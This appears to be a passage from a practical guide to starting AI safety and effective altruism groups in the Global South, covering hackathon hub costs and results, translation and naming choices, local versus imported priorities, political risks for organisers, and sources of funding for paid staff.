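Running a hub can cost much less cash. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that the Mérida and Guadalajara hubs cost 38,728 pesos in total, or about $35 for each of the 65 attendees. Universities and a state innovation centre provided the venues for free. In Bogotá, food alone cost about $48 a person.

The Mexican hubs needed more people to organise them. Six organisers prepared for three months, and six volunteers helped at the event. If each organiser worked five hours a week for twelve weeks, at the same assumed $15 an hour, their time was worth $5,400. Including it raises the cost to about $118 a participant, most of it for unpaid labour.

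Of the 106 people who registered, 61% attended: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. They were mostly students or people early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. The organisers thought the introductory talks they had held in the preceding months clearly improved the proposals. In a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, they learned that many participants expected to build a product, which gave mentors time to steer them towards a research question. In Bogotá, by contrast, the opening talks did not engage the audience, and the organiser thought they might have reduced attendance over the following days.

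AI Safety México also thought that working mainly in Spanish had removed a barrier, and that running two hubs at once was worth the extra planning because it reached people a single-city event would have missed. Mérida did benefit, drawing more than twice as many participants as Guadalajara. But neither hub had a comparison group, so these lessons are the organisers' informed impressions.

### What the results say about the 17 cities

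Bogotá's teams earned 4 of the 13 recognitions: two wins and two honourable mentions. The table uses results that the Bogotá organiser compiled from Apart's records. The last two columns count the reports that scored in the top tenth and top fifth of all 216.

| Hub city | Reports | Winners | Honourable mentions | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
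| Bengaluru | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bogotá | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mérida | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hanoi | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harare | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lusaka | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
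| Florianópolis | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Da Nang | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bogotá did remarkably well, but most of the other differences between hubs could be luck. If every report had the same chance of reaching the top fifth, a hub with 21 reports would place two or fewer there about 18% of the time, so New Delhi's result is only weak evidence that its reports were worse. A hub with five reports would place none there about a third of the time. Da Nang's only report reached the top tenth, but a single report is very little evidence about a hub.

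By the same calculation, a hub with 11 reports would place six or more in the top fifth by luck about 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 17 hubs would do so is higher, but still below one in five. Bogotá's teams were therefore probably better than average, though this could be due as much to the organiser's careful selection from a large pool of applicants as to anything about the city.

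The prizes are a poor way to compare regions because Apart decided in advance to give three to Latin America, two to the Asia-Pacific region and one to Africa. Colombian teams, including one that worked remotely from Cali, won all three Latin American prizes, but they did not have to compete with Asian teams for them.

The hubs also offered very different events. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) advertised a one-day event at a university in New Delhi, while Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* described a three-day residential event in Florianópolis. *Global South AIS Hackathon*, the notice for Hanoi, promised computing credits, which Bogotá lacked. Organisers in Colombia and Mexico recruited their own judges, so marking standards may have differed. The project counts are also uncertain, since AI Safety México reports about 19 projects but the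 table has only 14 for its two cities, perhaps because teams gave their own locations.

The results also don't show that a physical hub improves the work. The 17 hub cities supplied 129 of the reports. The other 87 came from elsewhere and won four of the six prizes. However, 23% of reports from hub cities reached the top fifth, compared with about 15% of the rest. The case for a physical hub is stronger if its purpose is to help people in one city meet each other.

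### Whether organiser time was the limit

The Bogotá organiser concluded that his own time, rather than talent or money, had limited the hub. He did the outreach, mentoring and follow-up on evenings and weekends, and could not keep up with the people who wanted to continue working together afterwards. There were 179 applicants for about 40 places, which supports his view that the city did not lack interested people.

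Bogotá seems to have had plenty of capable beginners but too few people who could supervise them. The technical teams told him they needed more in-person help, but his strongest technical mentors were available only online because most of Colombia's specialists live abroad. He is a political scientist, so putting in more hours himself would not have solved this, though it might have helped him recruit supervisors.

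Because the organiser worked unpaid, money did not limit the weekend, but it would limit what comes next. At $15 an hour, a full-time organiser would cost about $30,000 a year, nearly nine times the weekend's cash cost. After the first event, a shortage of organiser time is largely a shortage of money to pay organisers. The weekend's organiser was also asking readers to fund him to do the work full-time, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

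Mexico offers a little evidence. Its six organisers had twice as long to prepare, but only one of their reports reached the top fifth. Extra organising time evidently does not guarantee better research, at least when all participants are beginners. A fairer test would be to pay organisers for one day a week at several randomly chosen hubs among the 17, then count how many participants in each city were still doing AI safety work after six months.

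### What AI tools did and could not do

The Bogotá organiser could prepare in six weeks partly because he relied heavily on AI agents. He used Claude Code, a programming agent, to rebuild the group's website in Spanish and English. Codex, a similar tool, found WhatsApp groups for people in Colombian technology and drafted a message for each. He used another service to research possible speakers and judges, and sent automated but personalised emails to about 50 professors. This outreach and posts on LinkedIn brought more than 3,000 people to the website. The tools cost about $330. He spent another $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which produced one application.

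The organiser thought the list of speakers and judges did most to attract strong applicants. AI could help find these people, but they came because they were willing to give their time to a local event. Several other jobs still needed a person. A volunteer opened the weekend with an AI-generated governance talk that fell flat, and the organiser, short of sleep, had not checked the material. Even with the tools, he overlooked the election, and he is still looking for an experienced co-director.

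A founder can reasonably expect AI to shorten the work on websites, translation and first drafts of messages. It is harder to say by how much if he has never organised a hackathon without it. If every new group sends automated emails to the same professors, the professors may soon stop answering.

### Following up

Research on hackathons in other fields suggests that most projects end soon after the event. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (2022) reviewed earlier studies and found that teams often abandon their projects even when they mean to continue. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a study of five teams at a Microsoft hackathon, where about 70% of participants wanted to carry on with their project. A few months later, two of the five projects were set to continue, but without their original members, although one team leader was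 trying to stay involved.

Microsoft employees had jobs to return to, so they are only loosely comparable to students. Still, a founder should use the reports to find promising people and not expect many of the reports to become finished research. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) adds that prizes encourage teams to continue, but only for a short time. It recommends involving people who can help a project afterwards, which means approaching possible supervisors before the event.

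The usual method is to talk with each person who finished. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* (2025) asked local organisers to do this with every engaged participant after the course. In Bogotá, the organiser talked with people individually, held a reunion picnic, posted entry-level opportunities every day and encouraged people to apply for courses and conferences. One of the speakers began discussing a research group with him. At an hour per person, including time for notes, talking with the 25 people who submitted reports would take 25 hours.

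Follow-up depends on the city having something for people to do next, and it often fails because the organisers are exhausted. Gardner-Challis and Castaing admitted that the Australian course gave people too little support afterwards, although one participant had an offer from a research programme and three had found part-time work in the field. In Mexico, Apart chose one project for its fellowship, so AI Safety México did not have to create a next step for that team.

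### A plan for the first twelve months

The plan below suits a city with no group yet and a founder who can give about five hours a week, and more around events. The costs come from the examples above. The thresholds are judgements that a founder should adjust to the size of the city.

| Months | Activity | Cash cost | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ask around for helpers and hold one open talk | Under $100 | Two people besides the founder have each completed a task and will help for a year | Send interested people to an online course and stop |
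| 3–5 | Run one course for 15 to 20 people, preferably a shared one | Up to $500 for food | Half of them finish, and two will help with the next course | Try once more with different recruits, then stop |
| 6–8 | Prepare and hold a project weekend for 30 people, if possible as part of a larger event | $1,000 to $3,200 | Six teams submit work, and one mentor agrees to supervise a team afterwards | Return to courses and drop the hackathon |
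| 9–11 | Speak to everyone who submitted within two weeks, and again after three months | Almost nothing | Five people have done something that took effort, such as continuing a project or applying for a fellowship | Find out what stopped them before holding another event |
| 12 | Decide what the group should become | None | Two people could run it without the founder | Remain a small volunteer group, or close |

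The founder should write down the thresholds before starting, because volunteers who have worked on something for months find it hard to stop. The founder should also check for exams, public holidays and elections before choosing the weekend. In a city that already has several AI researchers, the group could skip the introductory course and begin with a project, which might save three months.

A group that meets the last condition can reasonably ask a funder to pay a part-time organiser. By then the founder will have worked at least 260 hours. At the rate assumed for Bogotá, that time is worth $3,900, which is probably more than the group's total spending. A group that stops after the course will have spent a few hundred dollars. Its organisers should tell participants who finished it about online courses and remote programmes they can join, since some of them may do well without a local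 group.

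## Earning local trust: language, priorities and institutions

A group that survives its first year will want to reach people its founders don't know, many of whom will never have heard of effective altruism or AI safety. The organisers have to choose which language to write in, what to call the group, which problems to put first, and whether to work alone or through a university or another body that local people already trust.

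### Whether to translate

Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, argued that most translation should wait. He co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours and had lived in China for almost a year. His main reason was that a poor first version is hard to undo. For example, many people still thought 80,000 Hours mainly told graduates to earn a lot and donate it, although its staff had often said that other careers usually did more good.

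Translators can also choose the wrong words. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice, was obviously foreign and sounded like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One proposed translation of "existential risk" was nearly the title of a computer game. The examples used to explain effective altruism may not suit new readers either. English introductions often recommend charities that work in Africa, but few Chinese donors give abroad. Todd suggested quoting Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BC.

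Todd recommended starting with conversations among a few people who understood both the culture and the ideas. Once a group had about 100 members, they could write material and test it on each other before publishing. He thought publishing in French was fairly safe, but advised waiting longest before publishing in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which did the early work in Germany and Switzerland, agreed. Two introductory books had come out in German, but most of the more advanced material had not. Journalists kept presenting the movement as a way to choose charities, or as the philosopher Peter Singer's views put into practice, and quoted his writing on infanticide. English-speaking readers often have the first misconception too, so the lack of translations was probably not the only cause.

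An organiser in Prague replied that waiting also had drawbacks. Todd wanted new groups to build ties with the core regions first, but on an academic salary alone, a trip to a conference in Oxford would have cost this organiser more than a month's disposable income. People there also tended to judge newcomers by their English, their university and whom they knew. Able volunteers had other things to do and might leave if they had to wait. The organiser preferred a middle course of short messages in the media, a few translated articles, and conferences for the details. Small countries could experiment because their mistakes would do limited damage, and a better version of the ideas might spread back to the core regions.

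Volunteers who translate into Portuguese found that if a group publishes nothing, readers get their first impression from pages written by others. According to *Translations: the Portuguese experience*, a hostile article about "defective altruism" was for some time among the top search results in Portuguese, and a prominent video described effective altruism as an NGO that used artificial intelligence to choose the best donation. The volunteers published almost 400 posts in seven years, and their site had about 25,000 views a year. But some outdated texts and amateurish translations were still among the most viewed, which is the problem Todd had predicted.

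Todd later wrote that he had become more favourable to expansion and might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures. He still thought the best way was to form a capable team of native speakers and then fund it well. Open Philanthropy moved in a similar direction. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* (2023) says it would shift away from funding people who wanted to translate alone, without overseeing others.

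Translations seem most useful when a course needs them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave a Brazilian organiser a grant to translate readings, partly for an online course at the Federal University of Uberlândia that did not require English. *Translations in Brazil* reports that the readings met this need but attracted little traffic, and that advertising would probably have brought in more people. The organiser thought most Brazilians likely to join the movement could already read English well enough. Readings are also not enough to keep a group active. In a progress report on Manifund, a Brazilian translator of AI safety material wrote that one university study group seemed inactive and another was unsure how to continue, though a third was reviving.

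Translation has become much cheaper since 2018. *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* (2025) describes a Spanish library of over 650,000 words, whose editors aim to translate important new articles within a week. Old translations are therefore easier to replace, but someone still has to replace them. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* lists two Spanish chapters from the 2017 edition of its career guide and warns that translations may be out of date.

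AI can draft a translation quickly, but a native speaker should check it. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes a trial in which an AI model translated an essay on AI risk into 17 languages. The author was fluent in only one of them, Dutch, and could partly read Spanish. *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content* argues that some mistakes are worth accepting, because people who don't read English otherwise depend on local elites to decide which ideas deserve attention. This is a good argument for translating research papers, whose readers can allow for an odd phrase, but a weaker one for a group's home page, where a visitor may take the same phrase as a sign that the organisers are foreign or careless.

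Todd's warning therefore applies mainly to publicity. A new group can translate its course readings right away and correct them when participants misunderstand something. It also needs a short, accurate, dated page for journalists and curious strangers, and someone responsible for updating it. AI safety groups may have to write more of their own material. *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* (2026) reports that very little rigorous material on the subject exists even in Spanish.

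### What to call the group

A student group in Rotterdam, in Western Europe, named itself Positive Impact Society Erasmus. In *Why EA groups should not use "Effective Altruism" in their name* (2021), its founders explained that "-ism" sounded like a religion or political ideology and that many people did not know the word "altruism". Members elsewhere told them that the direct translation was awkward in German and Spanish but very positive in Polish, so organisers should test names with local people. The group grew from 6 to 24 active members in six months, but the founders guessed that only two or three of the members would not have found it under the usual name.

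If a group doesn't use effective altruism in its name, people can feel misled when they discover the connection later. The Rotterdam group dealt with this by mentioning it at almost all its events. A name can also keep a group focused on its purpose. One reader described a college group for effective animal advocacy that dropped "effective" from its name after its founder left, then turned to animal welfare in general.

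FTX's collapse gave groups another reason to avoid the name "effective altruism", but groups that use a different name still have the same funders. A grant from the movement's main funder will make a better news story if a journalist uncovers it than if the group has already disclosed it on its website.

A separate group for AI safety can appeal to engineers and officials who have no interest in charity or animal welfare. A staff member at EA Switzerland wrote in 2026 that outreach about particular problems, first AI safety and then biosecurity, had worked much better than outreach about general principles. He called this a fuzzy data point, and it comes from Western Europe. A city with four reliable organisers may not be able to run two groups, however. The same people could instead run an AI safety course under its own name and a small effective altruism meetup, as long as they are open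 about the link and don't expect course participants to join the movement.

### Imported and local priorities

Organisers who learned about AI safety from courses written in Oxford or Berkeley often start with the risk that advanced systems escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Many researchers in Africa are concerned first with local harms. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Apeagyei and colleagues, 2025) lists election interference with deepfakes, dependence on foreign companies for data, scarce computing power, lost jobs and environmental costs. The paper's plan, summarised under the same title by the Global Center on AI Governance (2025), includes an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

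Poor performance in local languages can be dangerous. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told a meeting about a local phrase that means a pregnant woman's waters have broken but translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* cites machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", and says tests of the most advanced models seldom include the languages where such mistakes occur.

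Critics also object to who sets the agenda. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies dominate rule-making and often sideline other countries' priorities. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), from a seminar in Cape Town, asks whose safety is at stake. The criticism extends beyond Africa. *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series from the American think tank Brookings, also covers South-East Asia and the environmental costs of AI for Pacific islands.

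The case for starting with local harms is that they already affect people and are easier for residents to identify than for a laboratory in California. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) adds that weak cybersecurity and governance leave people in African countries more exposed to harm from AI. Local people can also judge a new group more easily by its results on these problems than by its work to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

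The case for the imported agenda is that a catastrophe would cross borders. A pandemic started with the help of AI would kill people in Lagos as well as London, and Nigeria would have less money to respond. Few people anywhere work full-time on preventing such events, whereas election monitors, trade unions and development agencies already deal with some of the harms on the African list. A researcher in Nairobi has as much reason to work on extreme risks as one in Berkeley, and it would be condescending to assume that Africans should care only about African problems. Some African policy work already considers both agendas. For example, the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*, a paper on AI governance, discusses superintelligence and the calls to pause the training of powerful systems.

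People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will rank these problems differently, but a group also has to consider what it can change. Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger might still conclude that five people in Accra can do more to improve tests in Twi, widely spoken in Ghana, than to influence the design of the next model in San Francisco. A group with a strong mathematician and a good remote supervisor might reasonably conclude the opposite.

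Multilingual safety tests can serve both the local and the imported agenda. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a model's safeguards against dangerous requests may be weakest in languages with little training data. The native speakers who check whether a model gives sound medical advice in Hausa could also help check whether it refuses such requests. However, these are separate tests, and a good result on one is only weak evidence about the other. Other local harms, such as job losses, have much less in common with the imported agenda, and a group that works on them should do so because those harms matter in themselves.

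### Working through established institutions

Universities and research institutes give newcomers a way to work with people whom officials already know. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that the hub will spend three years on research, training and influencing policy, with partners including Masakhane and the Deep Learning Indaba. Jonathan Shock, who leads the university's AI work, said at the launch that existential risks were important but the effects of AI on peace and security in African societies had received far less attention.

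The university runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund it as part of a network of AI laboratories at African public universities. It is the network's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance.

Research organisations from several continents launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi. ("Global South" usually means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the technical university IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. They announced five projects for the first year:

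- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

| | African Hub | Global South Network | Volunteer group from effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A university and a research centre | Research and civil society organisations | Local volunteers, sometimes with a few paid staff |
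| Main aim | African research and influence on policy | Testing AI in real use and giving poorer countries a greater say | Bringing newcomers into work on extreme risks |
| Outside support | British and Canadian public money | Backing from India's AI Mission and promises from companies such as Microsoft | Small grants, often from core regions |
| Main threat to independence | Foreign governments can end the funding | It may have to criticise its supporters | A few funders with similar views |

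None of the three is fully independent. The African Hub's purpose is to put African priorities first, but two foreign governments pay for it, and either could cut its aid budget. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's AI Mission, said that his team had discussed the idea for the Global South Network with its founders from the start. This relationship gives the network access to a large government, but could make it awkward for the network to criticise that government's use of AI. It would face a similar difficulty if it found serious faults in Microsoft's products. Unpaid volunteers can say what they like, but those who hope for a salary have a reason to choose subjects they know their likely funders prefer.

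A volunteer group has little chance of matching these institutions' standing, but its members could write test questions in local languages, teach a session on extreme risks or help run a workshop. These communities already meet. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* records a discussion with Shock and Kenya's technology envoy, apparently organised by someone from AI Safety South Africa. Working with an institution also has drawbacks. Universities move slowly, and a group that joins a project on election interference may have little time left for its original work.

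The number of networks is becoming a problem. At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that other networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and called for them to coordinate. A founder should probably join one of these before creating another.

### Two warnings from Brazil

In a 2023 essay, the Condor Camp organiser warned people starting AI safety work in low- and middle-income countries that amateurs who approached officials too early might not get a second chance. The organiser advised new groups to begin with teaching, build a record of good work and get approval from experienced people before approaching senior officials.

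The evidence for this is thin. The professors who compared AI safety to a cult were warning newcomers, and the essay does not describe an official who refused to meet a group again after a bad meeting. In the debate over translation, one participant thought the Effective Altruism Foundation's campaigns in Germany and Switzerland had caused no backlash, although the people who began them had little policy experience, but he had not tracked how many succeeded. Such failures are also hard to see, because an unimpressed official will usually just stop replying.

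More than 100 countries now take part in international discussions of AI, according to a UN official at the New Delhi launch, and officials can learn about AI risk from many sources. One poor presentation is therefore less likely than in 2023 to discredit the whole subject, but it could do more harm to the group that gave it, because that group is now easier to replace. A new group can reduce this risk by answering a public consultation or helping an established institute with a report before it asks for a meeting with a minister. Waiting also has a drawback, since early groups might set the terms of the debate, as the essay acknowledged.

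The other warning was that talk of AI risk might strengthen calls to catch up in AI, because an official who hears that the technology could transform the world may decide that the country needs more of it. Brazilian presidents on both the left and the right had presented environmental protection as a luxury for rich countries, and the organiser expected governments to treat AI safety the same way.

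Concern about AI safety and the ambition to catch up in AI often appear together. The African agenda lists scarce computing power among the continent's risks and aims to strengthen its "technological sovereignty". But nobody has shown that safety warnings caused this ambition, and ChatGPT would have given governments plenty of reason to want AI without those warnings. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that spending on safety supports long-term development. That argument may persuade a finance ministry, but it also presents safety as a means to having more AI.

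The danger depends on what the country could build. More computing power for universities in Ghana would hardly affect the race to develop the most powerful systems, and might help researchers there test them. In China or a rich Gulf state, a message about how powerful AI will become could reach people able to pay for a leading AI project. Organisers there should be more careful about stressing this point, and should bring specific safety proposals to any meeting with officials. Another concern in the essay, that some trainees would go on to build more capable AI, is more about careers than policy.

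### Organisers in less free countries

In some countries, a mistake in outreach can endanger the organisers. A Chinese reader who lived in the West told Todd that, about ten years earlier, police had closely watched the activities of missionary friends, especially when local people took part. Their groups stayed below 20 people, and the police sometimes harassed them. The reader did not know whether this was still true or whether effective altruism would be treated the same way. Even so, the account suggests that private conversations, which Todd considered the safer form of outreach, may not always be safer for the people having them.

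Even a group that avoids politics can face legal danger. Since 2017, foreign NGOs working in mainland China have had to register with the police or carry out temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 made collusion with foreign forces a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Russia can prosecute people for taking part in an organisation it has declared "undesirable". Many other countries restrict foreign funding.

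A hub's priorities also affect the political risk it faces. A government may welcome research on keeping advanced AI under control, especially if it hopes to lead the field. It may be much less friendly to a group that studies election disinformation or AI surveillance if its own agencies are responsible for them. Putting local harms first, as critics ask organisers to do, can therefore be the riskier choice.

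Local organisers should decide what to publish and whom to invite, because they and their families have to stay if something goes wrong, while foreign visitors can usually fly home. They should first talk to a lawyer and to people who run similar groups in the country. Working through a university course is often safer for them than working through an independent association with foreign money. A funder who normally asks for photographs and a public list of members should accept a private report instead.

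## Paying for staff, legal status and a shared office

Volunteers can run a course or a project weekend, but most cannot meet a dean or a civil servant during working hours. A group that wants lasting local partners will eventually need to pay someone to maintain those relationships. Few people have such jobs. *Regional EA groups should incubate more*, by an organiser at EA Switzerland, estimated in September 2026 that about 25 city and national effective altruism groups worldwide employed the equivalent of 40 to 50 full-time organisers.

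### When to pay an organiser

A first salary makes sense when volunteers are turning work away and people outside the group have shown they want more of that work. The Swiss organiser looks for people who give something without being paid, such as a professor who spends a weekend on the project, a ministry that agrees to a second meeting, or people who come to a third event without a reminder. Attendance by twenty people at a free event with catering is weak evidence of demand.

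Groups also wait too long to apply for money. In Switzerland, projects that had passed these tests sometimes relied on volunteers for years because nobody applied.

A group that has completed the first year's plan could start by employing a half-time organiser for a year. The funder can then compare two similar years, one with a paid organiser and one without. The group and the funder should both track whether volunteers stay, because a salary adds little if it only replaces work that volunteers used to do.

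The best volunteer is not always the best employee. EA Switzerland advertised the first job in each of its new projects and received more than 30 applications every time, although nobody had come forward to start those projects. A founder in Lusaka may get fewer applicants than one in Zurich, a rich city with two large universities, but an open advertisement costs almost nothing.

### What the job involves and what it pays

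A group with one or two staff typically runs an introductory course once or twice a year, offers career advice, and organizes university talks, regular social events and a yearly retreat. Its staff also write a newsletter, answer newcomers' questions, support volunteers in other cities, and raise the money for their own salaries.

Much of an organiser's work happens between events. *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*, an account of eight months as an organiser in Barcelona, describes weeks of conversations with one person who was trying to choose a career, and introductions between people who should have met a year earlier. Barcelona is in Western Europe, but an organiser in Manila would do similar work.

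Two grants described earlier give an idea of pay outside the core regions. Cape Town's $12,000 for four months and the $27,000 requested in Buenos Aires for one and a half people for six months both work out at $36,000 for a full-time year. The Swiss organiser puts the cost of a project with its first paid employee at $100,000 to $250,000, roughly three to seven times as much, though this includes costs other than pay.

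A founder can set the lower limit for a salary by asking what the same person would earn locally as a charity manager or university lecturer. The upper limit is harder to find, because a good organiser who speaks English may be able to work remotely for a foreign employer at several times the local rate. If the hub matches that offer, local donors could never take over the salary, and volunteers may resent a colleague who earns five times as much as their professors. Paying somewhat more than a comparable local job pays, with a contract longer than a year, will probably keep more people than a high salary that might end in six months.

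A grant for staff has to cover the employer's taxes and insurance as well as salaries. Organisers who receive a personal grant from abroad often have to pay these taxes and insurance themselves, and get no sick pay or pension. If the grant is in dollars and the rent is in pesos, the contract should specify who bears any loss from exchange rate changes.

### Overwork, insecure contracts and succession

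Organisers in rich countries already find the job insecure. An organiser in Switzerland calls it an unattractive career, with low pay, year-to-year grants and little recognition outside the movement. Staff are always rushed and have no time to work out which of their activities are worth doing.

The organiser of the Barcelona group spent many hours on a report for its funder, although the funder had recommended no more than three. On the call that followed, the group's evaluator said the method for assessing such grants was probably not the right one. The group asked how to strengthen its work, but the answer was too vague to use. The organiser advises others to seek a second source of funding from the first day.

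The two organisers describe long hours, unclear standards and the possibility of losing their jobs at the next funding decision, which would wear most people down. Neither reports a medical case of burnout, and two people who chose to write about their frustrations cannot show how common burnout is.

The risk is probably greater in poorer countries. Replying to the Barcelona account, a reader who had watched several organisers get into difficulty said that large organisations without staff in a region often ask local people for referrals and free career advice. These requests feel like a promise of funding that may never come. The Barcelona organiser had experienced something similar. An organiser in Accra could agree to a fixed number of unpaid hours and a date for reviewing them, then quote a price for any further work.

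Even with paid staff, a group may be unable to run without its founder. To check this, the Swiss organiser suggests imagining that the founder takes two months off. If the next round of a programme would start late, the group still depends on one person. A real two-month absence, perhaps for a holiday or parental leave, would also test this.

In *EA group organizer career paths outside of EA*, a former organiser recommends that two or three committed people run a group from the start, or that a new organiser first work at an established one. A hub can also prepare for an organiser's departure by letting a deputy run one whole course, giving two people access to the bank account, and introducing the deputy to every funder and university contact. A month's overlap between the departing organiser and their successor would cost about $3,000 at the Cape Town rate. This is much less than the cost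 of rebuilding a group, but few one-year grants include it.

### Where the money comes from in late 2026

Most of the money for organisers comes from a handful of funders, and some of them accept applications only at certain times.

| Source | Open to a new hub in October 2026? | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants | No | Salaries at selected established groups |
| CEA's Group Support Grants | Yes | Running expenses |
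| EA Infrastructure Fund | Yes | Salaries and projects |
| Coefficient Giving's careers programme | No, but it may reopen in 2027 | Career advice, fellowships and new organisations |
| Coefficient Giving's call on AI, health and wellbeing | No | Research, policy and field-building for poorer countries |
| Manifund | Yes | Small or unusual projects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | In yearly rounds | Mostly AI organisations |

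**Community Building Grants.** In March 2026, CEA announced that EA Funds, a group of donor funds that has belonged to CEA since 2025, is taking over evaluating grants for this programme. CEA also announced that it has ended most of its other support for grantees, including regular check-ins and the yearly retreat in its old form. Grantees now run their own calls and chat space.

Naomi N (2026) explains in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that CEA wanted to concentrate on programmes that can grow. Its regional conferences follow a standard model that works in many cities, whereas the best groups do different things and depend heavily on who leads them. CEA had also concluded that most of the grants programme's benefit came from the money. Naomi N expected the change to do some harm, since some grantees had asked for more guidance and groups may now find it harder to recruit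 and keep organisers. One reader suspected that CEA had undervalued encouragement because it is hard to measure.

The change matters more for a lone organiser in a new hub than for one in Berlin, who can ask nearby colleagues. But it will directly affect few new hubs. *EA Community Building Grants*, updated in September 2026, confirms that the programme is still closed to new applicants. Three of its eleven grantees this year are outside the core regions: EA Australia, EA Israel and AI Safety India.

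Groups outside the programme can apply to the **EA Infrastructure Fund**, which usually gives between $5,000 and $200,000, according to Grantable's *EA Infrastructure Fund Grant*. Besceli's *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (2025) reports that the fund made 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024, of which $375,700 went to effective altruism groups. At the Cape Town rate, $375,700 would pay about ten full-time organisers worldwide. Besceli expected total grants to double to $2.8 million in 2025, leaving $0.9 million, or about four months' spending at the 2025 rate, unless donors gave more. In spring 2026 the fund was looking for a full-time head, who would also manage Community Building Grants. The director of EA Funds admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions.

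Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has been paying some groups directly. Its *RFP on Effective Careers* invited applications from organisations that help people find high-impact work, and it later awarded about $13.1 million to 28 of the 474 applicants. The most common grants were for career advice and fellowship programmes linked to effective altruism, in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged these programmes by how many career changes they could bring about for the money. The Swiss organiser says the grants were explicitly not for general community building, so a group that mainly runs socials and reading groups would have had little chance.

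Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another call, which offered $10 million to $30 million for work on AI and human wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call covered field-building and policy but excluded the development of new AI tools. A hub already working on local harms would have had a stronger application than one that took up the subject just to apply.

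AI safety groups may also benefit from Coefficient Giving's two-year, $50 million grant to Kairos, which supports university groups. The grant is nearly four times the total for the careers call. Kairos plans to help start new organisations, so a student group in São Paulo may find it easier to get help from Kairos than to win its own grant from Coefficient Giving.

**Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.** On Manifund, a founder publishes a proposal and a budget, which individual donors or people with money to allocate can fund. This suits a hub that needs $5,000 quickly, if its founder is willing to discuss the group's finances in public. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 89 organisations in 2025, most of them working on AI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* introduced matching pledges, which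 pay out only when other donors give. A group with a $20,000 pledge matched one to one must raise $20,000 elsewhere to receive all of it. Such a pledge could help a hub approach local donors, but it does not help with urgent costs such as next month's rent.

British and Canadian public funds pay for the African hub in Cape Town, and universities in Mexico provided free rooms for the hackathon there. Some national groups have also found private donors. According to one member, the donor circle Meta Charity Funders supported groups in Indonesia, New Zealand and the Philippines after CEA stopped supporting them. Rooms, part of a lecturer's time or company sponsorship for a course may be easier to get locally than a salary.

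### Whether grants favour places near the funders

In late 2019 an anonymous member of the effective altruism community examined three programmes that funded community building and found that just over half the money had gone to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% to Europe as a whole. European groups had 89.5% of the staff paid through Community Building Grants, North American groups 9.6% and Australian groups 0.8%. That left almost nothing for Asia, Africa and Latin America, which had about 12% of local groups, according to survey figures that CEA quoted.

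The Czech Republic was an exception, with 9.8% of the staff, nearly as many as all the groups outside Europe combined. Its organisers had met people from Oxford early on.

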